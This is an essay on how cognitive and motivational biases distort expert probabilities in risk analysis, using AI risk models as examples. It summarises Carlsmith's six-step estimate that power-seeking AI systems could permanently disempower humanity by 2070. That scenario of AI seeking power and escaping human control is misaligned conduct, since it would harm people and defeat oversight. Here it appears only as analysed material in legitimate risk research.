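# Motivational and Cognitive Biases in Expert Estimates of Risk

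## How expert probabilities enter a risk estimate and how they go wrong

Motivational and cognitive biases cause systematic errors in the probabilities that experts give to risk analysts. A cognitive bias comes from how people process information, and it occurs regardless of the answer they hope for. A motivational bias comes from how desirable an outcome, choice or conclusion is to the person judging it, and it can be deliberate or unconscious. Both matter most for events that have rarely or never happened, because there is little to check the estimates against.

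Analysts obtain such numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts when data are scarce. The procedure fixes the questions, when the experts answer alone and when they talk, and how their answers are combined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the kind of model that needs these numbers to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts broke the catastrophic failure of a reactor into smaller events, assigned each a probability, and combined the probabilities into one estimate. When nobody has failure statistics for one of the smaller events, analysts have to ask experts for its probability.

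Analysts of AI risk often have to ask experts for probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as both laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each pathway is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to do this. Experiments and historical records supply only some of the inputs these estimates need. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, show that a capability exists but provide little evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Incident records are patchy, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether an AI system played a part. The catastrophes that worry people most have no record at all. Jackson and colleagues,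 who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describe elicitation as partly a way to compensate for these gaps, but warn that relying on it heavily moves the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. They also call expert judgment "susceptible to mental biases".

### A chain of six probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a well-known example of what happens to an expert's numbers inside a model. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith, who then worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, finished the report in April 2021, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2022. He supplied the numbers himself, without a panel or facilitator. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but the original six numbers are still useful because he published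 each one with his reasons.

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Carlsmith's second step, for instance, asks how likely strong incentives to build a certain kind of AI system are, supposing that building it has become possible and affordable. The systems in question outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. The probability that all six steps come true is the product of the six numbers:

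0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The table shows the product after each step in the chain, next to what it would be if every answer were lower by a tenth of its value.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Lowered by a tenth | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 72% | 42.1% |
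| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 36% | 15.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 58.5% | 8.9% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 36% | 3.2% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 85.5% | 2.7% |

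Multiplying the probabilities is exact even when the steps are closely related, provided that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Estimating such conditional probabilities is harder than it sounds. To answer the fifth question properly, an expert has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of unintended damage, and forecast from there. An expert who forecasts from today's world instead will usually give too low a probability, because the earlier failures are evidence that things are going badly. Carlsmith names this as a risk of his own method. He also gives an example of conditioning correctly, in a three-step version of the argument that drops the step about incentives. His probability that safe systems will be much harder to build falls from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying.

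The three-step version gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 4.6%, close to the original. This is only weak confirmation, because Carlsmith was trying to make the versions agree and says he had grown used to thinking in the six steps.

### Tilt and scatter

Lowering each of the six answers by a tenth multiplies the result by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the final risk falls by nearly half, from 5.1% to 2.7%. None of the six changes would look odd to a reviewer, who could not say that 40% is right for step three and 36% is wrong. Raising the first five answers by a tenth and the last one to certainty increases the final risk to 8.7%. Two experts with these small, opposite tilts would differ by at most 16 percentage points on any single step, but their final estimates would differ by more than a factor of three.

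A tilt of this kind is a bias, a consistent error in one direction. Noise is error that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no preferred direction. Suppose each of the six answers is again off by a tenth, but a coin toss decides the direction each time. All six are low in only one of the 64 equally likely patterns of highs and lows. In 50 of the 64, the product is within about 21% of the original (ignoring the small complication that 95% cannot rise by a full tenth). With three errors each way, it drops by only 3%. Noise therefore partly cancels within a chain, and it cancels further when an analyst averages over people. If twenty experts' errors are independent, the typical error of their average is less than a quarter of a single expert's, but averaging does not reduce a bias they all share.

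Carlsmith's account of his own estimate contains plausible examples of both noise and bias. He writes that his central figure moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are salient to him at the time. That variation is mostly noise, and it is so wide that a single estimate could not reveal a bias that halved the answer. He also reports that the people he talks to most about the subject are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and he expects this to affect his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. Any effect on his numbers probably would not average out over repeated estimates. He tried, "hazily" as he puts it, to allow for it in the six probabilities, but outsiders cannot tell whether he allowed too little or too much.

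Several cognitive biases could skew the estimates of someone with no preference about the answer. Anchoring pulls an estimate toward a number already in mind, so a reader who has just seen Carlsmith's 40% will tend to give a figure closer to 40% than they otherwise would. Availability is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so people can rely on a vivid recent incident instead of a frequency. Overconfidence is being surer than one's accuracy warrants. A common form of it, overprecision, is stating ranges that are too narrow for what one knows.

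### What the analyst can see

Experts' probabilities are usually tested for calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency with which the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Carlsmith's estimate concerns a single catastrophe by 2070, and if it doesn't happen, 5% and 0.5% will both seem reasonable. Jackson and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI risk models in general, because validating these models requires comparing them with the outcomes they are meant to help people avoid.

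An analyst can measure noise in expert estimates without knowing the truth, by putting the same question to one person twice or to two equally informed people and comparing the answers. Measuring bias requires a standard to compare the estimates against, because the members of a panel can agree closely and all be wrong.

The analyst also has to ask whether the number on the form is the one the expert believes. In belief distortion, the motive changes what the expert believes. In reporting distortion, the expert believes one number and states another. Carlsmith's later career gives a concrete way to picture the difference. He went on to join Anthropic, an AI developer, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* he discussed what holding the company's equity might do to his judgment. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably see it lose value, and still recognised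 "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader objected that someone whose job includes evaluating the company's AI should not stand to lose a great deal of money if the evaluation goes badly. Equity of this kind is an outside stake: something an expert gains or loses from an estimate or its consequences, apart from any payment for accuracy. (The move came years after the estimate of 2021, so this stake cannot have shaped it.)

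A shareholder in an AI company who answers Carlsmith's fourth question might give the reassuring arguments slightly more weight than she otherwise would and sincerely arrive at 58.5%. Or she might believe 65% but write down 58.5% because a higher number could hurt the share price. The analyst receives the same figure in both cases, and the model multiplies it in the same way. A promise of anonymity might get her to report 65% if she was shading her answer, but it would do little to change a sincere 58.5%.

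### From an expert's answer to a model parameter

Current methods are more elaborate than one author estimating six numbers. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes a procedure it had tested mainly on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these quantities first for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using historical rates where they exist.

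Experts then estimate how much AI changes the probability of success at each step. Murray and colleagues ask how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to succeed at a step if a given benchmark task is the hardest the system can solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty and draw a curve through the answers. When a new system comes out, its benchmark score corresponds to a point on the curve, and the probability at that point goes into the risk model.

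The experts answer under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They estimate alone, discuss their estimates as a group, and revise them, and the analysts then combine the revised estimates. Because each expert commits to a figure before hearing anyone else's, colleagues' numbers cannot anchor the first round, although they can influence the second. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The analysts fit a probability distribution to these answers. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values along the steps of the attack. The result is a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

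Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps each expert's view of the world intact, along with any bias in it. If one of five experts who would otherwise agree on a six-step chain lowers every probability by a tenth of its value, the average risk falls by about 9%. If all five do so, the average falls by 47%, and the shape of the spread does not reveal the shift.

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts notice bad numbers. They took twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity specialist was due to review, falsified three along with the reasons for them, and sent him the set. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three false numbers. It also used errors planted by someone else, and spotting those is a different task from spotting bias in one's own estimates.

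They concede that expert estimates "can reflect personal biases", and they guard against this by combining several experts' estimates and following the protocol. Combining helps to the extent that the experts' biases differ. Asking for bounds and a confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts also receive advice on forecasting and do simple calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. These measures should help a specialist who knows a lot about malware but has little practice with probabilities. It is less clear what they do when a specialist wants the answer to be low. She could do well on every calibration exercise, where she has no stake in the result, and still bias the six numbers that matter to her.

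Which errors in an expert's estimate come from wanting a particular answer? Would analysts' usual corrections remove those errors, or only the ones that an expert with no preferred answer would also make?

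## How decision analysts classify the two kinds of bias

Decision analysts have defined motivational bias in two ways, and the same estimate can count as biased under one definition but not the other. Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw (1990) measure cognitive bias against the rules of logic or mathematics, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to one. They measure motivational bias against the expert's own thinking, as the gap between what she thinks and what she reports. Meyer and Booker also wrote a practical guide for American nuclear regulators, *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1990), whose later book edition contains an early taxonomy of biases in elicitation.

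Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, judge cognitive bias against a formal rule. They define a judgment as motivationally biased when the desirability or undesirability of an event, consequence, outcome or choice influences it.

If the shareholder who answers Carlsmith's fourth question believes 65% but writes 58.5%, she has a motivational bias of 6.5 percentage points under both definitions. If she has sincerely talked herself into 58.5%, she has no motivational bias by Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw's standard, because she reports what she thinks. Her error isn't a cognitive bias by that standard either, because no rule of probability says that the answer should be 65%. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition does cover the error, but to measure it, an analyst would need the number she would have given if she had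 not cared, and she doesn't know that number herself.

Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw's older definition is broader in one respect. It counts a junior engineer as biased if he repeats his boss's figure while privately believing another, even if he has no wishes about the reactor. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt mention social pressure when they introduce motivational bias, but their formal definition depends on desirability, so it covers the engineer only if pleasing his boss counts as a desirable outcome. They also accept that experts who can't be bothered to think hard are a problem for elicitation, but they set such experts aside to concentrate on those who care which answer comes out.

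### The five motivational biases

The 2015 taxonomy has 26 entries. Twelve are cognitive biases that are difficult to correct, nine are cognitive biases that are easy to correct, and five are motivational. An expert who estimates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks could show any of the five:

- **Affect.** She dislikes the company that built the AI system, and this feeling raises her probabilities of harm.
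- **Confirmation.** She has long thought that AI adds little to an attacker's skills, and without noticing it she gives more attention to the incident reports that agree with her.
- **Desirability of a positive event.** She hopes that defenders will fix their software quickly, so she rates it as likelier than she should.
- **Undesirability of a negative event.** A successful attack would be so harmful that she prefers to err on the side of caution, and she gives a high figure.
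- **Desirability of an option.** She wants the company to release the system, so she lowers the probabilities that would count in favour of delay.

These biases can push one person's estimate in opposite directions. Someone may dread a large cyberattack and also want the system released. Her caution then raises her estimate of the attack's probability, while her desire for the release lowers it.

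Montibeller and von Winterfeldt are inconsistent about the direction of the fourth bias. They first define it as assigning lower probabilities to undesirable events, but then describe it as a desire to be prudent when estimating harm, which would normally raise the probabilities. Much of the evidence they cite concerns prudence, including people's pessimism about events in their own lives and risk assessments that deliberately use "conservative" estimates at each step. An analyst who corrected for this bias in the wrong direction would increase the error.

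The evidence is thinnest for the desirability of options, for which the authors report "only anecdotal evidence". Their example is biased probabilities and impacts in risk assessments at Defra, the British government's environment department. Their evidence for the desirability of events comes from games of chance, experts' forecasts of future developments, and project budgets. This difference is a problem when applying the taxonomy to AI risk, because companies and regulators often want an estimate to help them decide about a particular option, such as whether to release a model. An expert with a stake in that decision has a reason to favour the option, however she feels about the events she is estimating.

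### Why logic corrects some errors

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt use a classification from the psychologist Hal Arkes's *Costs and Benefits of Judgment Errors* (1991) to explain why some biases resist correction. Arkes sorts errors by their psychological origin. In a strategy-based error, the person uses a poor method of reasoning. An association-based error, such as availability, results from automatic links in memory. A psychophysically based error is a faulty translation from the size of a stimulus to the size of a response, such as the tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

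Logic can correct strategy errors because people can recognise a better method and then use it. Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability that the first three of Carlsmith's steps all happen and a 25% probability that all six do. This is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one part of it. The analyst can draw one circle inside another to show that every world in which all six steps happen is also a world in which the first three do. Few people then insist on their original answer. The analyst asks the expert for each conditional probability separately and multiplies them.

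Neglect of base rates has a similar cure. Suppose 1% of the files that reach a company are malicious, and a scanner flags 90% of the malicious files and 5% of the harmless ones. Someone who ignores how rare malicious files are will think that a flagged file is almost certainly malicious. The correct probability is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

An analyst avoids the error by asking for the three inputs and calculating the answer. Now suppose the expert would have to investigate every flagged file and wants the risk to look small. She estimates that 0.5% of files are malicious instead of 1%, and the same formula gives about 8%. The calculation is correct, but the answer is about half what it should be. An expert's estimates can be logically consistent with each other and still all be biased in the same direction.

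This is a good reason to expect motivational biases to persist despite the usual corrections. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt go further and claim that all motivational biases in decision and risk analysis are hard to correct. They classify all five as association-based, along with hard-to-correct cognitive biases such as overconfidence and availability.

The label does not fit all the cases they have in mind. One of their examples of motivational bias is a firm that underestimates a project's cost to make its bid more competitive. If the firm does so on purpose, no automatic association is involved. Arkes's scheme is about mistakes and does not cover lies. Lying may even be easier to correct than wishful thinking, provided the analyst can change what the liar stands to gain.

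The evidence for the general claim that motivational biases are hard to correct is also weak, and the claim partly reflects how little testing had been done. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call tests of methods against motivational bias "a virtually unexplored field". The only such method they know to have been tested is scoring rules, with mixed results. They also assume that careful selection of experts can deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest.

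Among the cognitive biases, the division between easy and difficult matches Arkes's classification by origin exactly. All nine easy biases are strategy-based and none of the twelve difficult ones is. But the entries for two related biases make this match less impressive. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class the effect of describing an outcome as a gain or a loss as psychophysical and difficult. They class the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, as strategy-based and easy, although they explain it by the greater weight that people give to losses. The two entries differ mainly in what the analyst can do. She can show a client that his buying and selling prices should converge, and she can leave sunk costs (money already spent) out of the model. An easy bias, then, is one that the analyst can keep out of the model, although Montibeller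 and von Winterfeldt accept that the client may still feel the "tug" of such considerations.

### Where each bias enters an estimate

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also classify the biases by the stage of the work they distort. Modeling an uncertain quantity has three stages.

| Stage | Cognitive biases | Motivational biases | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the target variable and the events behind it | Availability, oversimplified picture of the problem, omission of variables, overconfidence | Confirmation | Prompts for missing events, group elicitation, exercises to stimulate creativity |
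| Assessing probabilities | Anchoring, availability, equalizing, overconfidence, scaling | Affect, desirability | Training in probability, several experts, counterfactuals, hypothetical gambles, asking for probabilities at fixed values |
| Aggregating probabilities | Anchoring, overconfidence | Desirability | Balanced groups, a mix of individual and group work, counterfactuals, hypothetical gambles |

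In the first stage, people think of too few possibilities and are too sure that their list is complete. A route of attack missing from the model is given no probability, so it adds nothing to the estimated risk. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list only one motivational bias at this stage, but in discussing choices between options, they say that experts may leave out alternatives that compete with the one they prefer. An expert who wants a low estimate of risk could leave out a dangerous route for the same reason, so desirability probably belongs in the first row of the table too.

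In the second stage, the equalizing bias makes probabilities too similar, because people start from an even split between the possible outcomes and adjust it too little. Scaling biases come from the response scale itself, so an expert may answer differently on a linear scale than on a logarithmic one. Neither bias comes from the expert's wishes, but both can distort an answer that her wishes also distort.

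Multiplying one expert's probabilities along a chain or averaging several experts' probabilities by formula is computation and adds no new error of judgment. New biases enter when experts settle on a number by talking, because discussion can push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt favour a procedure from a nuclear power plant study that limits this effect. The experts exchange views on the issue and study it separately, then meet to compare their approaches without revealing any probabilities. Each expert then gives probabilities individually. The analysts display the results and let the experts debate them, and any expert may revise before the averaging. The experts don't have to agree, so the final result keeps a wide range of opinion.

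### Does confirmation bias need a motive?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define confirmation bias as a desire to confirm one's belief that makes a person unconsciously selective about evidence. Long before, psychologists had doubted that such a desire was needed to explain the bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what researchers had called confirmation bias is better explained by a general "positive test strategy", in which people check the cases where they expect their hypothesis to hold.

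An experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960 shows how people can go wrong by testing a guess only with examples they expect to fit, even when they have no reason to want the guess to be right. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and they proposed other sets of three to find out what the rule was. A participant who suspects "even numbers that rise by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12, and the experimenter will say that it fits. But the rule was any three rising numbers. She would have discovered her mistake by trying a set that she expected to fail, such as 3, 7, 20.

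Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, cite Wason's experiment and many others in which people favoured a hypothesis with no stake in the answer. They conclude that motivation is "not a necessary prerequisite" for processing information in line with one's beliefs. People do it even when they are trying to be unbiased. Oeberst and Imhoff propose that such processing, combined with a few basic beliefs such as "I make correct assessments of the world", could explain many biases that researchers usually study separately. They accept that motives may make a bias stronger or weaker.

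Some of the evidence for this view can be read another way. *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning* (Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff, 2025) describes a study by Engel and Glöckner in which participants took the role of prosecutor or defence counsel. They interpreted the same mixed evidence in favour of their assigned side and played down what conflicted with it. Oeberst and colleagues treat the role as a belief that the experimenters induced, but a participant playing a prosecutor may also want to win, even if only during the experiment. A study by Snyder and Swann, which they also discuss, is less open to this reading because participants only had to find out whether a stranger was an introvert or, in another group, an extravert. They searched mainly for signs of whichever trait the researchers had named.

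Motives can also produce selective search. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports experiments in which people sought out pleasant information. Their beliefs became more positive as a result, and they held them more confidently than beliefs based on less biased and more accurate information. Selective search therefore has at least two possible causes, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition includes only one.

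A further difficulty is that favouring one's existing belief isn't always a mistake. An expert with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of one surprising result from a sloppy experiment. MacCoun's (1998) review of cognitive and motivational sources of bias, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, observes that norms of good reasoning do not forbid every bias. The error is giving the old belief too much weight. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* proposes that this excess weight explains confirmation bias, anchoring and conservatism (revising a probability too little after new evidence). The 2015 taxonomy classifies these respectively as a motivational bias, a difficult cognitive bias and an easy cognitive bias.

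It makes more sense to treat confirmation bias as cognitive unless there is evidence that a preference is driving it. A risk analyst who excluded experts with shares in AI companies would not address the possible confirmation bias of an academic who owns no shares but has argued for ten years that AI is useless to hackers. She may privately hope that she is right, or she may just have read a great deal from one side of the debate. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest using several experts with different points of view, which is reasonable in either case.

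### Does affect belong with stakes?

It is also unclear where affect belongs in the taxonomy. A biologist who dreads engineered pandemics may overestimate their probability because of that dread. Her error fits the 2015 definition, because the event's undesirability influences her judgment. But unlike the shareholder, she is not trying to reach an answer she wants, and would be delighted to learn that the risk was tiny. Asking her to declare her financial interests would not correct this error, but describing the outcome neutrally might, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding "loaded descriptions".

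Oeberst and colleagues discuss a theory by Simon and Read that gives some support for keeping affect and stakes together. In this theory, the mind adjusts its beliefs and evidence until they fit with each other. A strong belief, an emotional state or a goal can each stay fixed while everything else adjusts to it. If the theory is right, affect, stakes and confirmation share a mechanism and differ in what triggers it. That would justify grouping affect with stakes, but it would also put strong beliefs in the same group, whether or not anyone wants them to be true.

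### Cause, symptom or remedy

Much of this confusion arises because the taxonomy uses three different criteria. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt identify a cognitive bias by its symptom, a departure from a formal rule, and a motivational bias by its cause. They further divide cognitive biases by remedy. The same estimate can therefore show both kinds of bias. For example, an expert who gives too narrow a range because she wants to look authoritative shows both overprecision, which is a cognitive bias, and a motivational bias.

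*A table of biases* separates symptom from cause by listing the violated norm in one column and a proposed explanation in another. It attributes the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, to their focus on the details of the case at hand. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite overoptimistic estimates for software projects as evidence of desirability bias, even where nobody gains from a false estimate. Both explanations fit the same symptom, so a late project does not show which one is correct.

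Classifying biases by cause would be preferable if anyone could observe causes reliably. Kunda (1990), whose work Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite for their definition, recalls that critics in the 1970s thought they could explain all the apparent evidence of motivated reasoning without motives. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* describes a circularity in cognitive explanations based on limited mental capacity, because researchers often infer the limit from the biases it is meant to explain. The cognitive biases also don't behave like a single group. In the study *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, people who were more susceptible to one of the biases tested, such as anchoring or framing, were not similarly susceptible to the others. "Cognitive" may be little more than a label for the biases that remain after the motivational ones are set aside.

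Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's later chapter, *Individual and group biases in value and uncertainty judgments* (2018), keeps the division, using overconfidence as the example of a cognitive bias and wishful thinking as the example of a motivational one. It also adds biases that arise in groups, whereas the 2015 article mostly assumed a single expert. However, the label "group" identifies where an error arises rather than its cause. Experts may converge on a colleague's figure because it anchored them or because they want to stay on good terms with him.

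Analysts can also sort biases by remedy alone. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) base their classification of debiasing methods on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's distinction between faults in the person and faults in the task. The analyst addresses faults in the person with training or better tools, and faults in the task by changing the task. This suits a working analyst, who has to deal with a biased estimate before anyone has established the psychological cause. It gives less guidance when a skilled expert with a clear task wants a particular answer.

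Whether a remedy corrects motivational bias depends on how the analyst defines that bias. In one technique that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend, an expert first gives a median, the value that she thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The analyst then offers her two imaginary bets with the same prize, one that the truth is above the median and one that it is below. If the median is her real opinion, she should not care which bet she gets. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one bet and are then easily persuaded to move the median until the preference disappears. The technique measures the gap between what an expert reports and what she believes, which is how Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw defined motivational bias. An expert whose wishes have already changed her belief will be indifferent between the bets, so the technique will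 not detect her bias.

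## How wanting a conclusion changes reasoning

A shareholder who sincerely lowers her answer to Carlsmith's fourth question from 65% to 58.5% has to get there by reasoning, because she could hardly believe a number she knew she had picked for her own comfort. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that a motive works by changing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a question, and that the person then reasons from these in the ordinary way.

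Kunda bases her theory on a distinction between two kinds of motive. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular one. People can have both at once. The shareholder probably wants to forecast well, and she also wants the company's AI systems to be safe.

### Accuracy goals

Experimenters usually create an accuracy goal by making mistakes matter more to participants without making any particular answer more attractive. They might warn participants that others will ask them to justify their judgments. In the experiments that Kunda reviews, such participants anchored less when judging probabilities and relied less on first impressions. Tetlock and Kim found that such participants also predicted strangers' answers to a personality test more accurately and were less overconfident about their predictions.

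In Tetlock's experiments, the instruction reduced bias when participants received it before they saw the evidence, but had no effect when it came after the evidence and before the judgment. Kunda concludes that an accuracy goal works by changing how people take information in. This could be a problem for expert elicitation, because an expert who has read about AI for ten years has already taken in most of her evidence by the time an analyst asks her to be accurate. The parallel is loose, though, since one of these experiments used a simulated murder trial.

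An accuracy goal helps only if people know a better method, recognise that it is better and can recall it. In several studies, incentives or instructions to be accurate did not remove bias. Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant information about a person influenced participants more when they expected to justify their predictions.

### Directional goals

According to Kunda, people with a directional goal try to justify the conclusion they want well enough to persuade a "dispassionate observer". They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine what they find into new beliefs. If they can build a good enough case, they accept the conclusion. They don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have argued for the opposite conclusion.

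Klein and Kunda showed participants a man who got a perfect score on a sample of history trivia. Participants who expected to be his partner in a later game rated him as better at history than those who expected to play against him. Given his perfect score, even the future opponents judged him better than average. But they rated the average student as better at the game than the future partners did, and thought luck played a larger role, which made the man's performance seem less impressive. An expert could respond similarly to a worrying safety test, accepting that the AI system failed but deciding that the test was unrealistic.

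Directional goals may also affect which rule of inference people use. Ginossar and Trope gave participants a problem in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. People typically neglect the base rate in this problem, the share of cabs that are green. Participants asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use it, and when it was low they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green. A motive seems to have led them to the better rule. Kunda points out that the study did not establish whether they would also have used a base rate that hurt their client, so playing a lawyer may simply have made them think harder.

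If an expert's motives determine which rules of reasoning she applies, a reviewer cannot infer from her sound methods that she is impartial. She might ask for base rates whenever someone makes an alarming claim, and be right to ask each time, but forget about them when the claim is reassuring.

Kunda considers the possibility that a motive affects only which question people ask themselves. In one study, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted. The shareholder may similarly ask herself "Will these systems be safe?", and the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described would then lead her to look for cases where they are. If this is the motive's only effect, motivational and cognitive bias share most of their mechanism. An analyst could even produce the same bias in an expert with no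 preference by asking how likely an attack is to fail instead of how likely it is to succeed.

Motives may do more than this, for example by making people keep asking questions until they find a reason to reject unwelcome evidence. Kunda could not settle whether they do, and she calls her case for biased memory search "by no means ironclad" because most of the evidence is indirect.

### What people can justify and what others can check

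Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only to the extent that they can justify it to themselves, a limit called the plausibility constraint. In an experiment by Sherman and Kunda, participants read a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those with a personal reason to disbelieve the result rated the study's methods as less sound than other participants did, but they still recognised which of the methods were stronger and which were weaker.

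People also need information they can use to justify the conclusion they want. In several experiments, participants who expected to date someone, or to work with them for a reward, liked that person more. Omoto and Borgida found no such effect when men knew little about a woman beyond her preferences in things like food and colours. Kunda takes this to suggest that a wish biases an impression only when the information is rich enough to support the desired view. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, add that motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is ambiguous. Desire should therefore bias reasoning most when there is plenty of evidence and it points in different directions.

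Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, propose a further limit, which they call a verifiability constraint. People's wishes should bias a judgment less when they expect that it can be checked. Someone predicting tomorrow's stock market will soon find out whether they were right, so they may be less optimistic for fear of being wrong or disappointed. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study of caffeine has much less reason to worry about being proved wrong.

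Krizan and Windschitl give the fact that predictions can be checked against outcomes as one reason to study desire's effect on predictions separately from other motivated reasoning. They do not measure how much expecting such a check reduces bias. Experiments on desire's effect on predictions have had mixed results.

An expert may have to justify an estimate that later events can barely test. If she estimates how many malicious files a company will receive next month, she has to give reasons now, and her estimate will later be compared with the actual count. If she answers Carlsmith's fourth question, a panel can still make her defend 58.5%, but she could find respectable arguments for either that number or 65%, and no later count will show which probability was right.

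### From memory to judgment

Hutmacher and colleagues review the evidence for motivated reasoning at each stage of information processing. Before answering, the shareholder may recall a reassuring safety test more easily than an alarming one. A meta-analysis by Eagly and colleagues found that people remember information better when it fits their preferences, but the effect was small and varied a good deal between studies. More recent work suggests that selective memory often plays little part in motivated reasoning. One possible reason is that remembering unwelcome facts helps people prepare a reply to them.

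Next the expert looks for new information, and may read the company's safety report but skip its critics. There is fairly broad evidence for such selective exposure: people generally prefer information that agrees with them, in traditional media, online and in the people they spend time with. Neal and colleagues observed it in the diagnostic reasoning of clinical psychologists, so professional training does not reliably prevent it. But the size of the effect again varies between studies. Some people seek out opposing views, either to understand them or to explain them away, so an analyst can't tell from an expert's reading list whether she has searched impartially.

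Researchers have most often studied the last stage, when people evaluate the information they have found, and the evidence is clearest there. People rate information more favourably when it fits their preferences. In an experiment that Kunda describes, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine. This makes a motive a more likely explanation, but it does not fully rule out prior beliefs.

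Psychologists explain biased evaluation in two ways. One account, which Kunda's theory supports, is that people use different kinds of reasoning for welcome and unwelcome evidence. The shareholder might judge a critic's experiment against an ideal one, but the company's against the usual industry standard. The other account, associated with Peter Ditto, is that people examine unwelcome evidence more thoroughly. The shareholder might accept the company's experiment after reading a summary, but spend an evening looking for mistakes in the critic's. Even if all the mistakes she finds are real, her conclusion would still be biased because she never looked for similar mistakes in the company's work. Hutmacher and colleagues think both processes may operate together.

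Finally, the expert has to revise her probability estimate. Some researchers think that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Others argue that this pattern is a statistical artifact of the experiments, or that people cannot control the revision itself and can only influence the evidence that goes into it. Hutmacher and colleagues leave this dispute open.

### The price of a pleasant belief

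None of this predicts how large the bias will be. Economists have approached that question by treating beliefs as having benefits and drawbacks. In *Mindful Economics*, Benabou and Tirole (2016) argue that people hold some beliefs partly because they value them, usually weighing these benefits and drawbacks implicitly. They list hope, moral self-esteem and social identity among the needs that beliefs can serve. These needs can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it. For example, a researcher who has warned about AI for years may want to believe the warnings were justified.

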